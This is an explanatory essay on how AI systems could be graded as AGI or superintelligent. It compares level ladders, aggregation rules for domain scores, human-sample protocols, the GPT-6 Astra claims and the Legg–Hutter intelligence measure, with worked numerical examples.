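Forecasters can also calculate how long it would take to reach a rung they choose. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a working week, or between five and six doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, a system with a one-week horizon would have successors with a one-year horizon after about 20 months. This assumes that the trend continues and that METR or someone else can still measure horizons of that length. Whether a system that reached the chosen rung would be AGI depends on the definition of AGI, which can't be derived from time horizons.

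## Can a system be graded as AGI?

Morris and colleagues propose a ladder on which a system must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks to reach Level 2, "Competent AGI". They do not specify which tasks count, what share of them a system must pass, or whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, are compulsory. An examiner would need these details to check whether a system qualifies.

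People can reasonably answer these questions differently, so the same system can count as AGI under one set of answers but not under another. Much of the argument in September 2026 over whether AGI had arrived came from these differences.

### A benchmark that keeps growing

Morris and colleagues think nobody could list everything a sufficiently general system can do. They propose a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks under an agreed procedure. It would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social skills and creativity, as well as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They prefer tasks that people value in real life, even if a person has to judge the results, because tests that a computer can score easily may miss the skills people care about.

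When a benchmark keeps gaining new tasks, it is easier to reject a grade than to confirm one. To show that a system is below a level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A long series of passes is less conclusive, since the system may fail the next task somebody adds. Morris and colleagues settle for a practical standard, which is to assume that a system has reached the level if it passes the great majority of tasks, including newly added ones. At some point, any undiscovered failures will be too specialised to matter.

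One failed task probably wouldn't be enough to reject a grade. Morris and colleagues hesitate to name the share of tasks a system must pass, but they expect it to be very high and below 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent and still fail at some things. In this respect their grade is easier to check than SAE Level 5, which a car doesn't meet if there is one class of ordinary roads it can't drive on.

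But the share of tasks a system passes depends on who adds the tasks. Suppose the pass mark is 90 per cent and a system passes 95 tasks out of 100. A sceptic adds ten tasks that the system fails, and its share drops to 86 per cent (95 out of 110). A supporter then adds 50 that it passes, and its share rises to nearly 91 per cent (145 out of 160). The system has lost the grade and regained it without changing. So the procedure for adding tasks matters as much as the pass mark, and Morris and colleagues don't say what that procedure should be.

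### Two systems and four rules

Even a fixed set of tasks doesn't produce a grade until someone chooses an aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one result. For example, testers might score two systems from 0 to 100 in ten domains. System X gets 95 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth, while System Y gets 70 in all ten.

| Rule | X | Y | Which does better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten scores | 85.5 | 70 | X |
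| Lowest score | 0 | 70 | Y |
| At least 60 in nine domains | Pass | Pass | Neither |
| At least 60 in all ten domains | Fail | Pass | Y |

If the third rule required 80 instead of 60, X would pass and Y would fail. Someone who favored either system could find a sensible-looking rule that puts it ahead.

Measuring the distance to a perfect score doesn't settle it either, because X is missing fewer points in total (145 against 300) but its largest gap is bigger (100 against 30).

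It would help to know what the tenth domain is. Few employers will care if X can't recognise musical rhythms, but if it can't remember anything from one day to the next, they will have to explain every project again each morning, however good it is at the work. A rule that made memory compulsory and rhythm optional would distinguish these cases, but none of the four rules in the table does.

### An AGI score out of 100

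*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) answers all three of the open questions. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results by looking for abilities that tend to go together. The paper adapts the theory into ten domains, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and counts a system that scores 100 per cent as AGI.

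The table gives the points out of ten that they awarded to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
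| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
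| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the project's website, with no newer scores. The scores are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026, because the longest time horizon METR has measured has grown since GPT-5 from about two hours to about a working week.

At 100 per cent the weights don't matter, because a system has to pass everything. They matter for every lower score, and some are hard to defend. Moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth one point, the same as planning. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90 per cent on speed and zero on memory storage would get nine points for speed. Reynolds doubts that a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent.

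Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated this. They chose equal weights to give priority to breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. They warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage, almost exactly as system X does, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

A score of 100 per cent is also a higher standard than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that it represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which a university degree doesn't guarantee. Many graduates have forgotten calculus or can't sing in tune. A system could therefore beat most graduates in most domains and still score below 100 per cent.

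The definition specifies tasks and leaves the choice of test questions open, so anyone can grade a system by hand and use new questions when developers have trained their models on the old ones. But two graders may reach different totals. In the small pilot of a generalised TRL scale, grades based on brief descriptions could differ widely from person to person.

### A rule that penalises gaps

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, kept the ten domain scores and changed the way of combining them. Fourati's objection to the ordinary mean is that it lets brilliance in one domain make up for a complete failure in another. The alternative is a family of averages called generalised means:

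M = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where the s's are the scores, n is how many there are, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p gets smaller, the result moves towards the lowest score. For system X with p at 0.5, the calculation is:

1. Take the square root of each score. The root of 95 is about 9.75, and the root of 0 is 0.
2. Average the ten roots. Nine times 9.75, divided by ten, is about 8.77.
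3. Square the average. The result is about 77.

X has dropped from 85.5 to 77, while Y stays at 70 for every value of p because its scores are all equal. Y is higher than X when p is below about 0.35.

At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. To avoid relying on a single value of p, Fourati averages the results over p from −1 to 1. On that measure, X gets about half of Y's 70.

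| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary mean) | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 |

(Fourati's total for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

So GPT-5 was either more than halfway to AGI or about a quarter of the way, on practically the same test results. Neither figure measures how much work remained. Memory storage accounts for much of the difference. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that scores 30 in that domain and matches GPT-5 in the others. Its ordinary mean would be only three points higher, but by the same formula its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

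NASA rates a system only as mature as its least mature part, which amounts to taking the lowest score. This is a good engineering precedent for strict grading, and it makes sense for a spacecraft because every critical part has to work on the same mission. It makes less sense for an AI system that translates contracts and has no need to hear rhythms. How strict the rule should be depends on how often real tasks need all the abilities together, which neither set of scores measures.

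Fourati offers some outside evidence for the stricter measure. Versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's 24 on the stricter measure than to its 58. GPT-4 scored 6 per cent on a set of hard reasoning problems, close to its 7 on that measure. This is weak evidence because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams had passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026, but their programs are not 85 per cent of the way to AGI.

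A more serious problem is that the results of strict rules depend on how finely the abilities are divided. GPT-5 gets 70 for on-the-spot reasoning, but when Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean inside that domain, the score fell to 19 because the model had failed one small part, working out a hidden rule from feedback. With fine enough divisions, most educated adults would also score zero on something.

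### Comparing systems with a sample of people

In March 2026 a group at Google DeepMind that included Morris published a plan for a fuller test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and self-restraint). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

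Hendrycks and colleagues also have ten categories, but the same system could look quite different on the two lists. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Without the speed domain, GPT-5's score from Hendrycks and colleagues would rise from 57 per cent to 60 per cent (54 points out of 90). Burnell and colleagues treat social ability as a whole faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several domains and give only two points to understanding what other people believe. A system that often misreads people would therefore lose far more on Burnell and colleagues' list.

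The proposed protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, in varied formats and at varied levels of difficulty. They keep the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party audits the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. The sample is demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
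3. For each faculty, testers work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. They report the ten percentages as a profile, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each.

Burnell and colleagues describe what some profiles would mean but don't set a pass mark for AGI. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half the sample in each. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. If the scores of X and Y were percentiles, Y would be above the median in every faculty and X would not, even though X has the higher average.

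A system's rating depends heavily on which people it is compared with. The 2023 ladder compares it at each task with adults who have the relevant skill, while the new protocol uses educated adults in general, most of whom can't program. A system that writes a few lines of working code might outperform most of that general sample and still be far below the median programmer. It could look comfortably human-level under the new protocol and only "Emerging" on the 2023 ladder.

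Much of the test didn't exist when Burnell and colleagues wrote their paper. They found large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good benchmarks in other areas were public, so developers could have trained on the questions. Burnell and colleagues were working with academics to build private benchmarks. The three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems.

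Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about what to test. They would grade a whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the software around it. They admit this is a little like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are much warier of such aids. They call it a "contortion" when a system uses a very long working memory in place of lasting storage, or a search tool in place of reliable recall. So an assistant that looks up last week's conversation in a file may count as having a memory in Burnell's framework, but as masking the lack of one in Hendrycks's.

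### Testing something with no defined use

Some critics doubt that any choice of tasks would be good enough. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that engineers can use standard methods to test a system built for a specific application, but can't properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. Their objection is also about the missing mission specification. If a system is supposed to do anything for anyone, nobody can say which conditions to test it in or how much error is acceptable.

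Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made a related criticism of tests in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). They argue that researchers treated high scores on influential benchmarks such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, as progress in vision or language understanding in general, even though each benchmark contains only a particular selection of material. The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. He finds an arbitrary assortment of objects and a last door that leads outside to everything else.

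GPT-5's profile partly supports this criticism. Psychologists can infer a person's general ability from a short series of tests because people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. AI models also show this pattern to some extent, since a model that beats another on one benchmark usually beats it on many. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage, a combination almost never found in people without a brain injury. Its scores in the other nine domains would have given an examiner little reason to expect the zero.

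### The case for sampling

The best way to judge whether a system is AGI is to test it on tasks chosen at random from a stated list, much as a pollster chooses voters. Random selection makes it possible to estimate performance across the whole list without testing every task or assuming that the tasks are alike. For work tasks, one possible list is O*NET, a US government database that describes thousands of tasks across about 900 occupations.

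Suppose testers draw 1,000 tasks from such a list and a system does 930 of them at least as well as the median skilled worker. The 95 per cent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points. The system could therefore do somewhere between 91 and 95 per cent of the tasks on the list. If the pass mark is 90, it has passed, although nobody has tried most of the tasks. A sample can support this grade as well as refute it, because the claim is about a share of tasks and allows for exceptions.

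Random sampling also stops the sceptic and the supporter from choosing tasks to suit themselves, though they could still argue about the list. It answers much of Raji and colleagues' criticism, since "general" now means "across this list" and anyone can see what the list leaves out. O*NET, for instance, describes occupations, so it contains little of what people do for their families and friends. A random sample might hardly test an ability that testers consider essential, such as learning a new skill, so they could add a compulsory test of it.

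Gebru and Torres's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns safety. If a system passes 93 per cent of tasks, the average doesn't show whether it failed the rest by writing clumsy sentences or by prescribing fatal doses. A hospital that wanted a system to write prescriptions would need to specify the drugs, the patients and the acceptable error rate. If the system then wrote 3,000 test prescriptions without a serious error, the hospital could be about 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of serious errors was below 1 in 1,000, but only for similar patients and drugs. Burnell and colleagues agree that tests of cognitive ability can't replace tests in the setting where people will use the system.

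A grade of AGI could thus be a sound measure of capability and still not show that a system is safe. This limits how much the levels can help people assess risks, which was one of the purposes Morris and colleagues had in mind. A level can indicate which dangers to look for, but somebody still has to test for them in a particular use.

### The argument over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the AGI era had begun, and that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither statement included a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists.

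Morris and colleagues had already put ChatGPT at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", the lowest grade of AGI on their 2023 ladder. The question for Astra was which higher level it had reached, and people had different levels in mind. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues match that definition to Level 4, "Exceptional AGI", while several academic definitions fit Level 2. Someone could reasonably call Astra AGI at Level 2 and deny that it met OpenAI's own definition.

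Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure somebody would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He was asking whether Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and by that standard one such failure would rule out AGI. Brockman had emphasised how quickly Astra works through spreadsheets, forms and web pages. If AGI only requires doing a large share of valuable tasks, a few trivial failures wouldn't rule it out. Both men could be right about what Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

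Brockman also pointed to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The organisation behind it, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It tested about 500 members of the public, and its human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

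But Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. With ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent. With a set-up that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, it scored 99.9 per cent. The set-ups differ mostly in memory, and Burnell and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether memory supplied by the surrounding software should count. Someone grading whole systems can accept the higher score. ARC Prize publishes both scores, but thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard set-up. By December, a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent with the set-up that preserves hidden reasoning, according to Faisal.

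Even with the near-perfect score, ARC Prize didn't call Astra AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals and the world is messier. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop also thought the evidence was lacking. Their reservation is about which tasks count. The other results OpenAI reported were uneven. AGI Society lists 97.6 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These percentages aren't comparisons with people, but they suggest that the choice between an average and a minimum still matters a lot.

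Independent checking also matters. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of invented answers, for example, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back to 4.2.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, was impressed by the model but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He had earlier agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage on ten tasks, and success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. This rule specifies the tasks and how many a system must complete, but several of the tasks are extremely demanding. One is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which almost no educated adult could do. Marcus's list and Walsh's eight-year-old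 would therefore test nearly opposite ends of human ability, so a system might pass either test and fail the other.

When Astra came out, Marcus knew of no AI that had managed any of the ten tasks. One of them is to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. Within days, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations, and that Astra had formalised and verified the proof. The task covers arbitrary proofs, so one doesn't complete it, but this result brings at least this task much closer to completion. As AGI Society points out, a stronger model than Astra produced the proof, and when abilities are spread over several systems, no one system has them all.

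Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, rejected the claim about Astra on broader grounds. She told Information Age that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge it by. If AGI means "generally smarter than humans", she asked, which humans, at what, and with which tools? These are good questions that Brockman and Huang hadn't answered, but they can be answered. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a set of abilities and a standard of proficiency, and Burnell and colleagues described a sample of people and the test conditions. An examiner who accepted either specification could grade Astra against it, even if other people defined AGI differently.

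Microsoft and OpenAI once had a contract that depended on such a grade. Early on, they reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that could earn $100 billion in profit. That would be easy to check, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that a narrow product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any announcement of AGI by OpenAI, according to 虎嗅网's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. In April 2026 they changed the contract again. The payments now run until 2030 and Microsoft's licence until 2032, whether or not anyone has built AGI.

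## Can a system be graded as superintelligent?

Testers can show that a program is superhuman at chess, and a computer can confirm a proof that no mathematician had found. But most definitions of superintelligence require a system to be superhuman in general, and nobody has a workable test for that. Researchers have proposed several measures. One has a defined end point, which AI ladders supposedly lack, but it is among the hardest to use.

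### Outperforming everyone

Morris and colleagues rate a system on their ladder as superhuman if it "outperforms 100% of humans", and as a superintelligence if it does so across a wide range of tasks.

The 100% rule needs a different kind of evidence from the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile thresholds. Testers can estimate a percentile from a sample of people, but a sample can't confirm "100%" because it allows no exceptions, much like the claim that a Level 5 car can handle every ordinary road. Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen people with the relevant skill take a test and none beats the system. By the rule of three, the testers can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of all such people would beat it. In a profession of a million, that could still be 3,000 people. To lower the bound to one in a million, the testers would need a sample of 3 million, three times the size of the profession.

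Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest human score in every faculty. They mention the idea only in a footnote because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. Adding another thousand people to a large sample barely moves the median but can raise the maximum a lot if one of them is a prodigy.

Testers could compare a system with champions instead of a sample of people, but only where the champions are known. Chess players have competed in ranked play for more than a century, so a program that reliably beats the top ten would almost certainly beat everyone else. This makes Stockfish a safe example of a narrow superhuman system. Most work has no comparable competition, so nobody knows who is best in the world at drafting tenancy agreements or calming angry customers, and that person may never have taken a test. To grade a system as superintelligent,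 testers would have to find a different champion for nearly every task and show that the system beats each of them.

Some tasks also cannot be done better than the best humans already do them. Any careful adult can play noughts and crosses without losing, so no system can outperform 100 per cent of adults at it. Testers would have to leave such tasks off the list or count a tie as a pass.

### When there is nobody to compare with

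Morris and colleagues expect that a superintelligence might do things no human can do at all, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. Such abilities are superhuman by definition, because every human would score zero on a test of them.

Outperforming all humans is a very low bar when no human can do the task, as with interpreting whale calls. A program that correctly interprets one call in fifty would clear it, and so would a program that correctly interprets 49 in fifty. The human comparison puts both programs on the top rung and doesn't distinguish between them.

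An ability that people lack needn't involve much intelligence. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than almost anyone, yet Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0, "No AI".

Testers could still rank the two whale programs if they had an independent check, such as how well each predicts what the whales do next. So testers may be able to measure a system without a human baseline, but they have to find something else to measure it against.

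Comparing a system with individuals is also a problem for large projects. No single person can design every part of an airliner, so a system that designed a whole one badly would outperform every individual and still do worse than Airbus.

### Ten years of work with 2010 technology

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, avoid this problem in *From AGI to ASI* by comparing the system with groups. They describe a superintelligence as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. For example, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and textbooks of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better than such groups, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online essay *Keep the Future Human*,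 similarly requires capability beyond that of large collections of top experts combined.

The 2010 date is there because human performance keeps changing. Experts with better computers and textbooks can do more, so a bar set at "better than human experts" would rise every year. Without it, the experts could even spend the first few years building a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem, which would let them match any system. Genewein and colleagues think that ten years with 2010 technology wouldn't be enough to build one.

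A rung on a ladder should mean the same thing in 2030 as in 2026, and fixing the date of the human baseline helps with that. A baseline of people using current tools serves a different purpose. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a baseline may use AI tools, but they suggest comparing a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative. Similarly, a company deciding whether to replace a team will want to know what the team can do with today's tools.

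Nobody is likely to run the test. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years would do 200,000 years of work. At $100,000 per expert per year, one problem would cost $20 billion, and the definition covers virtually all tasks. The experts would have to ignore everything they had learned since 2010, and by the time they finished, the system would be ten years out of date. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks".

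An easier alternative is to test the system on problems that whole research fields worked on in the 2010s, because we know how far they got. If it solves one that thousands of people failed to solve, that is some evidence that it exceeds a group of that size. The evidence is patchy, because real fields are rarely well coordinated and few problems have had tens of thousands of experts working on them. Problems that people did solve are no use, since the answers are probably in the system's training data.

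Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a test that avoids that last difficulty. As Genewein and colleagues report, he would give an AI only the information available to Einstein in the early 1900s and see whether it came up with general relativity. Testers could recognise a success because they already know the theory, provided that nothing written later had slipped into the training data. But since Einstein came up with the theory himself, a system that did the same would have matched the best human on this problem without exceeding him.

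Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent if it performs about as well alone as with a large group of people helping it. Testers would then only have to check whether adding people improved the results. But this standard could be much harder to meet, since people with good AI tools might keep improving the results for a long time. They also worried that readers would conclude that people were obsolete, when people are still needed to judge which results are worth having. They kept the comparison with experts.

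### An end point for intelligence

*From AGI to ASI* also names a theoretical end point, an imaginary agent called AIXI. By definition, AIXI has the highest possible score on a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Both also worked on the 2026 report.

Legg and Hutter looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. Their summary was that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar when it is right. With fair coins, the best agent always guesses one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

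To turn this into a number, they add up the agent's rewards over all environments and give simple environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
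- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it. A long random string has a high one.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The set contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave the simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects the simple pattern should usually do well, so it scores higher under this weighting.

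With only three environments, the calculation might look like this:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.55** | **0.525** |

B does better in two of the three environments, but A gets the higher overall score because it excels in the simplest one. The formula is an aggregation rule, like the ones that turn ten domain scores into a grade of AGI.

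AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it might be. It initially gives simpler environments higher probability, updates the probabilities after each observation, and always takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. Other agents can beat it in particular environments, but none has a higher total reward across all environments when simpler ones are given more weight.

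So the measure has a final state, with nothing above it. Nolan never explained how to recognise his Maturity stage, whereas mathematicians can define AIXI exactly. But this doesn't provide a way to grade systems, first because nobody can compute K. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, you would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever. No general method can identify them in advance. AIXI isn't computable either, so nobody can build it. Genewein and colleagues point out that some algorithms approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for each small gain.

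This difficulty alone might not prevent testers from ranking systems. They could run two systems in a large sample of environments with short known programs and compare their rewards. They wouldn't have exact scores, but they might have a reasonable idea of which system's score was higher. They also wouldn't need to know anything about AIXI, which doesn't appear in the formula, just as Sen didn't need to know about Everest to compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley.

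### Which computer keeps the score?

The second difficulty would remain even if K were easy to compute. A program's length depends on the language it is written in or, strictly speaking, on the "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the program. An environment with a short description on one machine may have a long one on another.

Legg and Hutter thought that the choice of universal machine made little difference. Any such machine can run a translator that imitates any other, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to every program. A few hundred extra bits hardly matter for a string with a complexity of a billion bits. But the weights in the formula are powers of two, so a translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

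Suppose that on another machine, Environment 1 in the table has a complexity of 3 bits and Environment 3 has a complexity of 1 bit. Agent A's score then falls to 0.175 and agent B's rises to 0.75, so their order reverses even though both agents behave exactly as before.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect can be about as large as the scale allows. One of their proofs works as follows:

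1. Take a version of AIXI built for one reference machine and note its first action.
2. Design an environment in which that action leads to "hell", with no reward ever again, and any other first action leads to "heaven", with the full reward forever.
3. Choose weights that give this environment 0.999 of the total and leave 0.001 for all the others.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

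They also proved that, with suitable weights, an agent that does nothing can come as close as you like to the top score. They concluded that this kind of intelligence, which Hutter himself had helped to define, is "entirely subjective".

The choice of machine matters much less for systems that only predict. A predictor with the wrong machine makes a limited number of extra mistakes and then recovers, whereas an agent in hell can't. An agent that wrongly believes almost every action leads to hell will keep taking the one action it considers safe, so it never learns that it was mistaken.

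One can object that these weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural. But nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. They describe an attempt to define one by how easily machines can imitate each other, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Accepting only machines with a short translator to some standard machine just moves the choice to the standard machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out.

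Testers could choose the weights by convention, much as Epoch AI fixed two points on its index. They would then have to defend the convention to anyone whose system did badly, and explain why an average over all computable worlds should matter to people who live in only one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads, even though AIXI would do better than Google's driving system in environments unrelated to driving. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

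Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum with plenty of room above people, not as a literal measure. They argue that this continuum makes exact thresholds for AGI and superintelligence unnecessary. That is reasonable in a report about possible paths from AGI to superintelligence, but an examiner grading a particular system needs a threshold. Genewein and colleagues mention that one could restrict the set to tasks of human interest, though this would lose many of AIXI's guarantees. Someone would then have to draw up the list of tasks, as with AGI.

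### Twice the gap between good and best

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a definition that sounds much easier to apply. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is twice as far ahead of the best humans as they are ahead of the median professional. The group also uses a lower milestone, an AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance of reaching that milestone before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

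Measuring in human gaps has two advantages. It requires a definite margin, so a system that narrowly beats the champion doesn't qualify, and it doesn't require employing 20,000 experts for a decade. In chess, if the typical professional has a rating of 2500, Carlsen's peak of 2882 is 382 points higher. A threshold set at twice that gap above his peak would be 3646, and the best programs are close to it at a little over 3600. But if the typical professional is at 2400, the threshold rises to 3846, so an error of 100 points in that rating moves the threshold by 200.

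Chess ratings have equal steps, but most skills have no agreed scale, and the choice of unit can determine the result. Imagine that the median translator takes two hours to translate 1,000 words and the best takes one, with equal quality:

| Unit | Median | Best | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per hour | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Hours per 1,000 words | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Doublings of the median speed | 0 | 1 | 3 (4,000 words per hour) |

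The bar for superintelligence in translation could be 2,000 words an hour, 4,000 words an hour, or an impossible completion time of minus one hour, depending on how it is calculated. Percentages can also produce impossible bars. If the median doctor gets 80 per cent of diagnoses right and the best gets 95, a superintelligence would need to get 125 per cent right.

The AI Futures Project could fix this by choosing a unit for each task, but there are thousands of tasks. Its forecasting model mainly tracks how well AI does AI research, and the group calls the translation from that to general capabilities very rough.

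Another of the group's milestones, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", doesn't need a unit. Lifland and colleagues describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could partly test this by giving both teams the same project and comparing the results. The comparison is manageable because the milestone covers only one field.

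### Results that anyone can check

Testers can sometimes grade a system without comparing it with a human, because some results are far easier to check than to find. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors can take many computers months, but a laptop can confirm the answer instantly by multiplying the factors together.

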